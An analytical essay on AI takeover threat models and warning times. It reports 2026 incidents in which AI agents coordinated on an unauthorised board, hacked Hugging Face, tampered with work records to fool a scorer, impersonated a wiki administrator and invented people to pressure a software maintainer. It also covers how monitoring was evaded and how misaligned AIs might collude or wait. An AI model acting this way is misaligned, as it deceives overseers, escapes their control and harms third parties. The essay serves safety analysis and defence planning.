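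A combined attack could still defeat these defences, and Buterin names three conditions for resisting one. Local authorities that the AI doesn't control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. Defenders need all three conditions to hold. If each had an independent 80% chance, all three would hold about half the time.

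Even so, the defences can be useful without guaranteeing survival. An AI that already has a powerful position could lose it if an attack partly failed, so a high chance of partial failure might deter it. Carlsmith's comparison between a takeover and the AI's best benign alternative supports this, provided the AI expects to keep its position if it doesn't attack.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a rival company with a friendly AI could block any particular attack by preparing for it, but he doubts that such a rival would exist. In his picture of 2028, the leading companies and their AIs absorb or crush their competitors, and nobody has learned to make an AI loyal to anyone. He thinks that a friendly AI six months behind the leader would probably lose, and that companies that took the time to make their AI trustworthy would fall more than three months behind.

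The leading AI could also neglect the defences that would stop it. Kokotajlo expects it to fund many impressive safety projects but not those, and thinks people would never agree that the gaps were suspicious. Tom Davidson, who also writes about AI takeover, suggests in the same discussion that human experts could draw up their own list of the 50 most promising defences and compare it with the AI's. If the AI's list left out a good idea, that would be evidence against the AI. The test is sensible, but Davidson doubts that the company would make the effort.

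They also disagree about how much a six-month lead matters. Davidson points out that building physical infrastructure takes years, so a friendly AI six months behind could still have time to prepare. Kokotajlo distinguishes preventing a sudden, total victory from winning the war that follows. France, for example, might protect its power grid from hacking but still lose to a robot army built by the United States and China. He admits a real conflict would probably be messier than the one he and his colleagues described.

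Several rival AIs would not be enough if all were misaligned. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thinks they might join forces against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson replies that one of them could do better by reporting the others, because people can offer it a reward through courts and contracts they intend to uphold. An AI that plans to break the law has less to back its promises. Finnveden favours offering such deals but thinks people probably wouldn't offer enough.

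The dispute therefore depends more on who controls advanced AI during the waiting years than on air filters or software flaws. Buterin's defences need builders with a trustworthy AI that is nearly as capable as the leading AI and outside its control. Without such builders, a longer wait mainly helps the leading AI. In *AI 2027*, there are none by the end of 2027, so the later years of the scenario barely help defenders. If AI develops more slowly, people could build some of the defences before any system is powerful enough to interfere, and both men agree that this would improve the defenders' chances.

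## Which parts of this pattern have AI systems shown so far?

In 2026, AI systems coordinated in large numbers, acted together suddenly, hid some of what they did and tried to win people's help. These episodes lasted from hours to several weeks and mostly happened during tests. The systems improvised this behavior while trying to complete tasks. Investigators have reported no plan for long-term power behind it, and nobody has caught an AI system spending years preparing to seize power.

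### Coordination and sudden joint action

The largest known case is a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that work through long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

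The first message on the main board, late on 8 July, was a request for help with an impossible problem. (ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind.) Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. The next morning, an agent with a large budget became the main coordinator and began assigning work. For two days, the agents mostly looked for ways to fool the program that would score them. Then, early on 11 July, one of them found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

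The pace resembles the final step of a takeover plan, but the agents had not spent the earlier days preparing to attack Hugging Face. They switched to it because an opportunity appeared. They coordinated well enough to break into the company, but Wijk and his co-authors conclude that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. They believed the scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting answers they had worked out within hours of setting up the board.

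Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments that might help the others. This is some evidence for the assumption, common in takeover scenarios, that copies of an AI would cooperate. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, so the cooperation wasn't limited to identical copies. The cooperation may not have been spontaneous, because OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some circumstances. It also broke down at times. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

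Erasing the agents' messages did not stop them for long. In June, other agents had been leaving each other messages on the same internal system. OpenAI replaced the system on 6 July, which wiped the messages, and restarted its tests the next day. Within 24 hours, new agents were communicating again. They had no memory of the earlier messages, but having the same tendencies in a similar situation was enough for them to repeat the behaviour. Resetting what an AI has gained may therefore achieve little if its copies can quickly regain it.

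### Concealment

The agents in the Hugging Face incident often tried to hide things, but rarely from people. At least 20% of those studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. Whenever they gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer. They also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, usually when a check blocked their next step. Three to six agents considered telling a human what was going on, but none did.

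There is some doubt about this finding because the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read about 1,300 long transcripts. They used the model because they had only six days, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them.

Agents linked to OpenAI tried to get around a human moderator on DseWiki, a quiet German programming site. From May until 22 June, they used the site as a message board to swap answers to test problems and tips for cheating. When the moderator started deleting their pages, they created backups, and some impersonated the site's administrator, according to NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki. And A Hack That Went Undetected* (2026). However, many of them posted under names such as "OpenAIResearcher", which suggests they were not being careful to avoid notice.

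A few months earlier, METR had looked for more serious concealment in the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the models could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. The models were noticeably weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting opponents than at engineering. On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

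One of METR's researchers also spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software. But the software would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also read the researcher's notes. Current models depend on written reasoning for hard problems, so they would have to leave such notes. A system that reasoned in strings of numbers, like Sable, might not be caught this way.

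These conclusions describe models from early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. Companies could also withdraw from the study without anyone outside knowing, so one could have left to hide something embarrassing.

### Winning human help

In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is strong evidence that AI can win people over in conversation, but a takeover plan would usually need allies who keep helping for months, possibly while colleagues ask them awkward questions, rather than people who make a single decision to donate.

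The following month, an AI made a cruder attempt to win help during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity.

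Unlike Jia Tan, who spent years earning the trust of XZ Utils' developers, Mythos 5 had at most four days and tried to use invented supporters instead. Its goal was to finish its exercise, and AISI found no sign of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It hadn't told them to leave real people alone, and some task descriptions wrongly implied that no legitimate solution existed. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI cannot tell how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result.

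The Hugging Face agents were more restrained in one instance. An agent asked the others whether it should email a researcher for access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first one dropped it.

### Long planning

METR's best-known measure of planning ability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

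We can infer little from this about plans that last months. A year of full-time work contains about 125 stretches of 16 hours. Even if a model had a 95% chance of succeeding at each, rather than 50%, it would get through all 125 only about 0.2% of the time (0.95¹²⁵). If it noticed and repaired nine in ten of its failures, the figure would rise to about 53%. Long plans therefore depend heavily on recovering from mistakes, which is harder when the plan is secret, because a mistake that exposes it may be impossible to repair. METR found that agents could complete software projects that take experts weeks, but only where it is easy to check whether the work is going well. An AI building a secret network of allies would get few such checks.

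However, a long wait is not necessarily a long task. An AI that did its ordinary job for two years and acted when it saw a good opening would need hardly any more planning ability than its job required. It would also need a goal that survived retraining, and either a memory of the plan or the ability to work it out again, but a time horizon does not measure either of these requirements.

The Hugging Face agents showed a limited ability to continue one another's work. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a new agent with the same problem and a much larger budget, and the new agent used them to organise hundreds of others. The project outlasted many of the agents that contributed to it, but only by days.

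### How long discovery took

Several of these incidents took much longer to discover than to carry out.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the responsible organisation knew | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | May to 22 June | Weeks before early September | Outside researchers published on 4 September |
| Medicare files | 18 June | August | OpenAI told the government on 10 September |
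| Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| AISI's tests | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | AISI published a report |

In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to the American public health insurance programme. The company took at least six weeks to learn of it, and the government heard 12 weeks after it happened. In the AISI case, the security team noticed unusual data transfers three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

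The moderator of DseWiki noticed the agents' activity while it was happening. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits and that the moderator spent part of June deleting their pages by hand. But he couldn't stop the agents at their source. Four independent researchers found the pages in late August while looking for unauthorised AI behaviour, two months after the activity had ended.

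Citing a Reuters investigation, Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and disputed an outside expert's claim that the episode was hacking. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company later acknowledged its agents had used the site to coordinate. Developers may therefore recognise a problem well before governments or the public can react to it.

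These delays are worrying because most of the agents made little effort to hide from people. An AI that tried harder could presumably stay hidden for longer. But the delays also reflect monitoring that wasn't designed to catch this behavior, which developers can improve. AISI is introducing systems that watch tests as they run, and METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents defying their users, leaving test environments or faking results, but the number of undetected incidents is unknown.

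### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

An AI planning a treacherous turn would try to avoid incidents like these. To see what developers can learn about such a patient AI from a test, suppose they think a new model has an 80% chance of being safe, a 10% chance of being misaligned but impatient, and a 10% chance of being misaligned and patient. They give it a test that safe and patient models pass 99% of the time and impatient ones pass 20%. These numbers are invented, but the result is general.

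| Type of model | Before the test | If it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | 87% | 9% |
| Misaligned and impatient | 10% | 2% | 90% |
| Misaligned and patient | 10% | 11% | 1% |

A pass is evidence of safety because it lowers the total chance of misalignment from 20% to 13%, but it does this only by making an impatient misaligned model less likely. A safe model remains eight times as likely as a patient misaligned one however many similar tests are passed, so these tests can't lower the chance of misalignment below about 11%.

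Good behaviour cannot confirm the argument about patience either. The original 10% has to come from somewhere else, such as evidence about how training shapes goals. If failing a test would make someone more convinced that a model is misaligned, passing it should make them less convinced. Treating a clean record as a sign of cunning makes the suspicion impossible to disprove.

The incidents of 2026 are evidence that the models involved were not patient planners. A patient AI would have had a strong reason not to attack a well-known company for a clue about a test score, because the attack was bound to make people examine the AI more closely. The incidents are not evidence about whether models that have behaved well are patient planners.

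### Whether earlier models would give warning

Some alignment researchers reply that this kind of patience is unlikely to appear all at once. Developers release a series of models, each slightly more capable and more trusted than the last, so a growing tendency to pursue hidden goals should show up first in models too weak or careless to conceal it, and over much smaller prizes than control of the world. For a takeover to be the first sign, a model would have to develop hidden goals, care about nothing less than taking over, regard future models as its allies and wait for them, all without anyone noticing. These researchers also doubt the opening of the Sable story, because sixteen hours of extra computing adds little to the earlier training and probably wouldn't turn a well-behaved model into a misaligned one.

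The evidence from 2026 supports part of this reply. Models from more than one developer acted deceptively while they were still bad at deception, and it concerned test scores and hacking exercises.

But there may be a long gap between the first models that can reliably hide their aims and the first that could take over. Suppose the first kind arrived in 2028 and the second in 2031. Until 2028, developers could study misaligned models that hid their aims badly, but their methods would then have to work on three years of models that hid them well. The models they had caught might also be unusual, because they were the ones that got caught. If a new training method made deception disappear from the tests around 2028, developers couldn't tell whether it had removed the tendency to deceive or taught the model to hide it. If the misaligned models shared a goal, the earlier ones would lose little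 by waiting for the later ones to act.

The researchers who expect early signs accept that scheming and cooperation between AIs are among the hardest things to study, and that the signs might only show the problem getting worse, with no solution in sight. Their reply therefore gives good reason to expect some warning, but much less reason to expect developers to use it well. For example, OpenAI investigated its agents' behaviour in early July and restarted the tests within days, and the Hugging Face attack followed.

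Faster progress would leave less time to learn from early models. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress is now about twice as fast as before, a gap between generations that used to last two years would last one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from automated R&D. METR also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

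Developers can look for patience without waiting for misbehaviour. They can read a model's reasoning, as long as it remains readable. They could also train experimental models with conflicting goals, which would have less reason to wait for one another and more reason to take risks or accept a deal. Outsiders would need much better access to check the results. Wijk and his co-authors could not question the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only the company's report to work from in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). According to Mother Jones, Anthropic has since said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, but that access still depends on company policy.

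## How should a route's speed be judged when its last step is short?

Ze Shen Chin notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists "high velocity" among the characteristics that help to identify a systemic risk. But a route to power can be fast by one measure and slow by another. The bookkeeper's theft took an hour or three years, depending on what is counted, and the owner had eleven days to stop it.

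### Four measures

Four lengths of time are easy to confuse:

- The duration of the final step runs from the AI's first open action to the end of that action. It matters to people who will have to respond while the action is going on.
- The total time runs from the start of preparation to the point of no return. A forecaster needs it to estimate how soon a takeover could become unstoppable once an AI starts working towards one.
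- The warning time, from the first detectable sign to the point of no return, is the longest that defenders could have if they noticed the sign at once.
- The margin is the warning time minus the reaction time. If it is negative, defenders will be too late even if they make no mistakes.

Suppose an AI could take any of three routes, with invented dates. On the cyber route, it gains access to a country's power and banking networks, and the first sign is an account that nobody can explain. On the weapons route, it runs a drone factory, and the first sign is a production line making more drones than anyone ordered. On the persuasion route, it advises a government, and the first sign is that ministers have stopped overruling it. By month 20 it has too many supporters to be voted out, but it doesn't take formal command until month 24. Defenders need three months to react on any route.

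| Route | First sign | Point of no return | Final step | Warning time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Month 30 | Month 36 | One day | 6 months | +3 months |
| Weapons | Month 17 | Month 18 | Two weeks | 1 month | −2 months |
| Persuasion | Month 6 | Month 20 | One month, from month 24 | 14 months | +11 months |

The months count from the start of each route, so the month of the point of no return is also the route's total time. Cyberattack has the shortest final step but the longest total time. Weapons have the shortest total time and leave the least warning. A government that ranked the routes by their final steps would work on cyberattack first, where its defenders have three months to spare, and might neglect weapons, where they would be two months late. A quicker final step would not change these margins, as with the bookkeeper's transfer.

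In *Climate tipping points*, Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019) use a measure similar to the margin. They define urgency as the reaction time to an alert, τ, divided by the time left to intervene, T. When τ/T is above 1, they write, "we have lost control". In the example, the ratio is 0.5 for cyberattack, 3 for weapons and about 0.2 for persuasion. A ratio above 1 always means a negative margin. Defenders would then have to be faster by a factor equal to the ratio, which means saving as many months as the margin is below zero.

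Lenton and colleagues then multiply urgency by the probability of the bad outcome, p, and the damage it would do, D:

E = p × D × τ/T

A route that leaves little time is therefore not always the most important one. If the weapons route were a tenth as likely as the cyber route and equally harmful, it would score 0.3 and the cyber route 0.5. The formula is less useful once the ratio passes 1, because the score keeps rising as a reaction becomes less likely to work. At that point defenders should probably spend less on reacting and more on protections in place before the sign appears.

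### When the routes run together

An AI with a combined plan might want all three routes to reach the point of no return at the same time. It would start the cyber route at month 0, persuasion at month 16 and weapons at month 18, so that all three reached it at month 36. The first signs would appear at month 22 for persuasion, month 30 for cyberattack and month 35 for weapons. Defenders would have 14 months of warning if they understood the persuasion sign, six months if they didn't, and one month if they also missed the cyber sign.

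Staggering the starts helps the AI. If it needed all three routes and began them together, the plan would still take 36 months, but the persuasion sign would appear at month 6, giving defenders 30 months of warning. An AI that needed only one route would have less reason to stagger them. It could start all three at once and reach the point of no return on the weapons route at month 18, giving defenders 12 months of warning.

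Fourteen months is also the right figure only if stopping one route stops the plan. This holds if the AI needs every route, or if the sign of persuasion leads investigators to the other two. Otherwise the defenders have to stop each route separately, and they discover the weapons at month 35, two months too late. With the same dates, the margin is therefore +11 months if stopping one route is enough and −2 months if it isn't.

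The persuasion route's final step now begins at month 40. If the AI waited until then to act openly everywhere, the defenders would lose four months before seeing an attack.

### The gap in AI 2027

In the race ending of AI 2027, that gap is much longer. Humans probably lose control after December 2027, and the attack comes roughly two and a half years later, in mid-2030. Even if the builders in the economic zones could have stopped the AI until the end of 2028, the gap is still about 18 months.

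The margin in this story was probably positive, which means only that the defenders could have acted in time. The committee voted about two months before the deadline. In the AI Futures Project's account, officials had agreed in August 2027 to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres, so switching Agent-4 off might have taken only days.

By 2029, everyone in the story knows that the AIs would win a fight. Someone who judged the danger by whether an attack had happened would still feel safe, long after the chance to prevent one had passed.

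*The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, an earlier essay by the story's lead author, Kokotajlo, argues more generally that the date to plan around is the day when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. He was thinking partly of careers, since ten years of training are wasted if that day comes in five. In one of his examples, it comes before any AI has a plan or much general ability. Political factions use AI persuasion tools so effectively that governments and AI projects can no longer take the risk seriously, and nobody will restrain a dangerous system by the time one arrives.

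Kokotajlo accepts that influence might fade over several years instead of disappearing in a day. Any single date for the point of no return is then partly a choice. Suppose the defenders' chance of stopping a plan falls steadily from 90% at month 24 to 10% at month 40. The point of no return is month 32 if it means that their chance has fallen to 50%, and month 38 if it means 20%. Choosing one definition over the other changes the warning time by six months.

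The date of the point of no return also depends on who is defending and what they can do. An oversight committee can withdraw an AI system only while the committee still controls the computers, whereas construction workers can strike for as long as the AI needs buildings. Anyone who states a point of no return should therefore specify which defenders it applies to.

### Nuclear breakout

Governments have judged a threat by one of its steps before, using a country's nuclear "breakout time", which is how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to keep this at 12 months or more for at least a decade. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* explains that a single number is attractive because it gives policymakers a time frame for intervention. It also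 warns that the number can mislead, because it leaves out the complicated work of building a weapon and the political decision to build one.

An analysis by the Washington Institute gives an example in which breakout takes one month, not counting the time to design and assemble a device. Some experts thought that design and assembly would take Iran two years, while others assumed that Iran might already have done most of the work. With the same breakout time, a bomb would be about two years away on the first view and one month away on the second.

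The country might not take the step that was measured. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to these calculations, American intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to build a bomb in secret facilities than in the ones inspectors were watching. A developer could make the same mistake by timing how fast an AI could break out of its monitored data centre when a copy on somebody else's servers is the greater danger.

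Still, breakout time is reasonable to measure. Inspectors can watch an enrichment plant, but engineers can assemble a bomb in a building that nobody knows about, so producing the material may be the last stage that outsiders can reliably stop. The length of that stage is then a useful estimate of how much warning they would have. A short step deserves this much attention when it is the last one that defenders can see and prevent.

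### Preparation that others have already done

The worked example assumes that the AI does all its own preparation, but people might do much of it first, for ordinary reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three features of a system's surroundings that affect the risk of losing control: how critical the processes it works with are, what resources and channels it can reach, and what it has permission to do. It adds that money, strategic rivalry and the belief that early adopters gain a lasting advantage influence decisions about these features. For example, a power company might connect an AI to its control room and let it change settings without asking, to save fuel. If the company installs a misaligned successor the next year, that system will have everything it needs from the start.

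In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) call the general condition a "state of vulnerability". A society is in this state when an advanced AI has, or could get by itself, enough capability, resources, access and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers one. Humans can create the condition through their deployment decisions, or an AI can create it by getting around its limits. The trigger may be misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, an unforeseen failure in a system whose goals are fine.

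The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a takeover scenario of this kind. AI improves gradually, the economy relies on it more, and people patch each problem as it appears. Then, "on some Tuesday that starts out like any other", AIs become powerful enough that they could push humanity aside if they tried together. Nothing visible happens that day, and the AIs need not have planned for it.

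This objection seriously weakens total time as a measure of a route's speed. In the example, the AI spends 30 months getting into the networks, and the first sign is an account it should not have. If the operators have already given the AI that access and the authority to use it, it can skip the 30 months, and there is no unauthorized account to notice. At worst, only the final step is left. The total time and the warning time then fall to about a day, the margin falls from +3 months to about −3 months, and the route that looked slowest becomes the fastest by every measure.

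Preparation on one route can also serve another. Suppose the AI first spends 20 months winning over officials, who then give it the network access. If the rest of the cyber route takes its usual six months, the AI takes the networks after 26 months instead of 36. AI 2027 describes a simpler version, in which OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity. The choice looks sensible because Agent-4 is the best hacker available and the company fears Chinese spies, but it means Agent-4 doesn't have to break in.

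If people have mostly prepared a route themselves, defenders start to get useful warning when somebody proposes to hand over the access. Even without evidence of a plot, the power company's managers could have refused or limited the contract they signed and the permissions they approved. Stix and colleagues accordingly recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires, and checking in advance whether a failure could spread to other systems.

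They doubt that such restraint will last, because the economic and strategic benefits of wider access will keep growing. They think most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to a loss of control, since nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. For that situation, they advise using monitoring, technical limits and emergency plans to hold the danger in permanent suspension.

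This argument depends heavily on the word "eventually". A constant 1% chance of a trigger each year adds up to about 40% over 50 years. If better engineering halved the yearly chance every year, starting from 1%, the total would never exceed about 2%. Stix and colleagues can reply that wider deployment raises the risk at the same time, and that each new use of a system changes the risk again. Which effect is stronger is an open question, but a small recurring risk need not end in disaster.

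### Signs that defenders fail to recognise

A long warning time may also help little if nobody understands the sign. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–61, April 61* (1961), which the US State Department later published, American intelligence agencies expected to detect many Soviet preparations for war well in advance, but thought these would leave the Soviet Union's intent and timing unclear. They thought signs of last-minute preparations would be more specific but less likely to reach them in time.

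The margin can account for this, because reaction time includes the time needed to recognise a sign. Suppose that recognition normally takes one of the three months, and deciding and acting take the other two. Ministers who rarely overrule a good adviser look much like ministers under its control, so officials might need 13 months to recognise the persuasion sign. The reaction time is then 15 months and the margin is −1, so the defenders are too late to stop persuasion, which previously had the largest margin of the three routes.

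The earliest sign is therefore not always the one that saves them. If any recognised sign would be enough to stop a combined plan, the plan's margin is

M = max(P − sᵢ − rᵢ)

where P is the point of no return, sᵢ is the date of each sign and rᵢ is the time defenders need to react to it. In the staggered plan, persuasion gives 36 − 22 − 15 = −1, cyberattack gives 36 − 30 − 3 = +3, and weapons give 36 − 35 − 3 = −2. The defenders still have three months to spare, because of a sign that appears eight months after the first one.

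Military planners have used warning times despite these problems. In 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Unable to Launch Quick Attack, Secret U.S. Study Finds* reported that American agencies expected 33 to 44 days of warning before the most likely kind of Soviet attack in Europe. NATO had previously kept its forces ready for an attack after two weeks of mobilisation, or after almost no preparation. Suppose reinforcements needed 30 days to arrive. Under the new estimate, they would arrive 3 to 14 days before the attack, rather than 16 days after it as in the two-week case. An alliance that trusted the new estimate could send some troops home.

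If governments doubted the warning for ten days, they would lose most or all of that margin. The CIA's Cold War memorandum *Warning of War in Europe* predicted that warning would arrive in ambiguous increments that analysts would keep reassessing, and it stressed that much would depend on the policymakers who received them. A plan that relies on warning time should therefore allow for hesitation by the people being warned.

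A warning sign helps only if whoever recognises it tells others. In AI 2027, only the Chinese AI really understands what Agent-5 is doing in 2028, but it has hidden aims of its own and makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of warning anyone.

### An arbitrary starting date

The ratios for past surprise attacks changed greatly depending on when preparation was counted as starting, and a ranking of routes can change for the same reason. Suppose the AI on the cyber route spends its first 20 months doing ordinary maintenance for the network operators and only then forms its plan. Counted from the plan, the route takes 16 months instead of 36, which makes it faster than weapons (18 months) and persuasion (20 months).

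The warning time is still six months and the margin is still +3, because neither depends on when preparation started. Defenders may never learn when an AI formed its aim, which is a strong reason for them to prefer these two measures.

Choosing the first detectable sign also takes some judgement. An investigator who rereads old records after an attack will nearly always find something suspicious from long before, which makes the warning time look longer than it was. Defenders can avoid this by deciding beforehand which monitoring they are counting on. A sign visible only to someone who read every email in a ministry shouldn't count if nobody does that.

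### People who can respond only at the end

For a hospital manager, the length of the final step matters a great deal and the total time hardly matters, because she cannot investigate an AI's influence over ministers but can start the generators and switch to paper records when the network fails. If this switchover takes six hours and the final step takes one day, the hospital can work safely for the last 18 hours of the attack. If the final step takes one hour, she needs to have automated the switchover in advance.

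The length of the last step also matters to anyone who might stop the takeover at the last moment, as governments have sometimes stopped coups. The worked example assumes that no final step starts before the point of no return, but this may not hold. If an AI's open action is the first sign of a takeover and has to run for ten days before it succeeds, a government that needs a week to act has three days to spare, and one that needs a month is too late.

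People may still be able to limit the damage from an event after they can no longer prevent it. Lenton and colleagues make this argument about ice sheets. They thought the world might already be committed to around ten metres of sea-level rise, and that reaching net zero emissions would take at least 30 years. But the rise could take 10,000 years at 1.5 °C of warming and less than 1,000 above 2 °C, so people would still have some control over its speed. A takeover that nobody can reverse might similarly leave time to save lives, if its last stage is slow enough and the people nearby are prepared.

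### Choosing a measure

Engineers who design automatic shutdowns, backup power or emergency drills should judge a route's speed by how long its final step takes, because they need to know whether they would have a minute, a day or a month to respond. They should prepare for the shortest plausible case.

The total time is more useful for forecasts, and for defences that take years to build. If protecting a city's water supply takes two years, work that starts on the same day as the AI's preparation would finish within the cyber route's 36 months but not within the weapons route's 18 months. Nobody will know when that day is, so such projects have to start on a general expectation of danger. Forecasters should also subtract the time saved by any access that people have already granted the AI.

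People who run the monitoring can use warning time to see where an earlier sign would help. The margin is the best of the four measures for a government or developer deciding which route to work on. On the weapons route, defenders could add a month to the margin by finding a sign a month earlier, reacting a month faster, or delaying the point of no return by a month once the sign has appeared, so they can choose whichever is easiest. Slowing the AI before the first sign would not change the margin, but it would give them longer to build defences.

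Any single margin should be treated with caution, because both the warning time and the reaction time are guesses. Suppose the warning on the cyber route is equally likely to be two, six or ten months. The average warning is still six months and the average margin still +3, but there is a one in three chance that a three-month reaction will be too slow. The probability that the margin is positive, here two in three, is a better basis for a decision than the average. A government that wants better odds needs to be able to react within two months.
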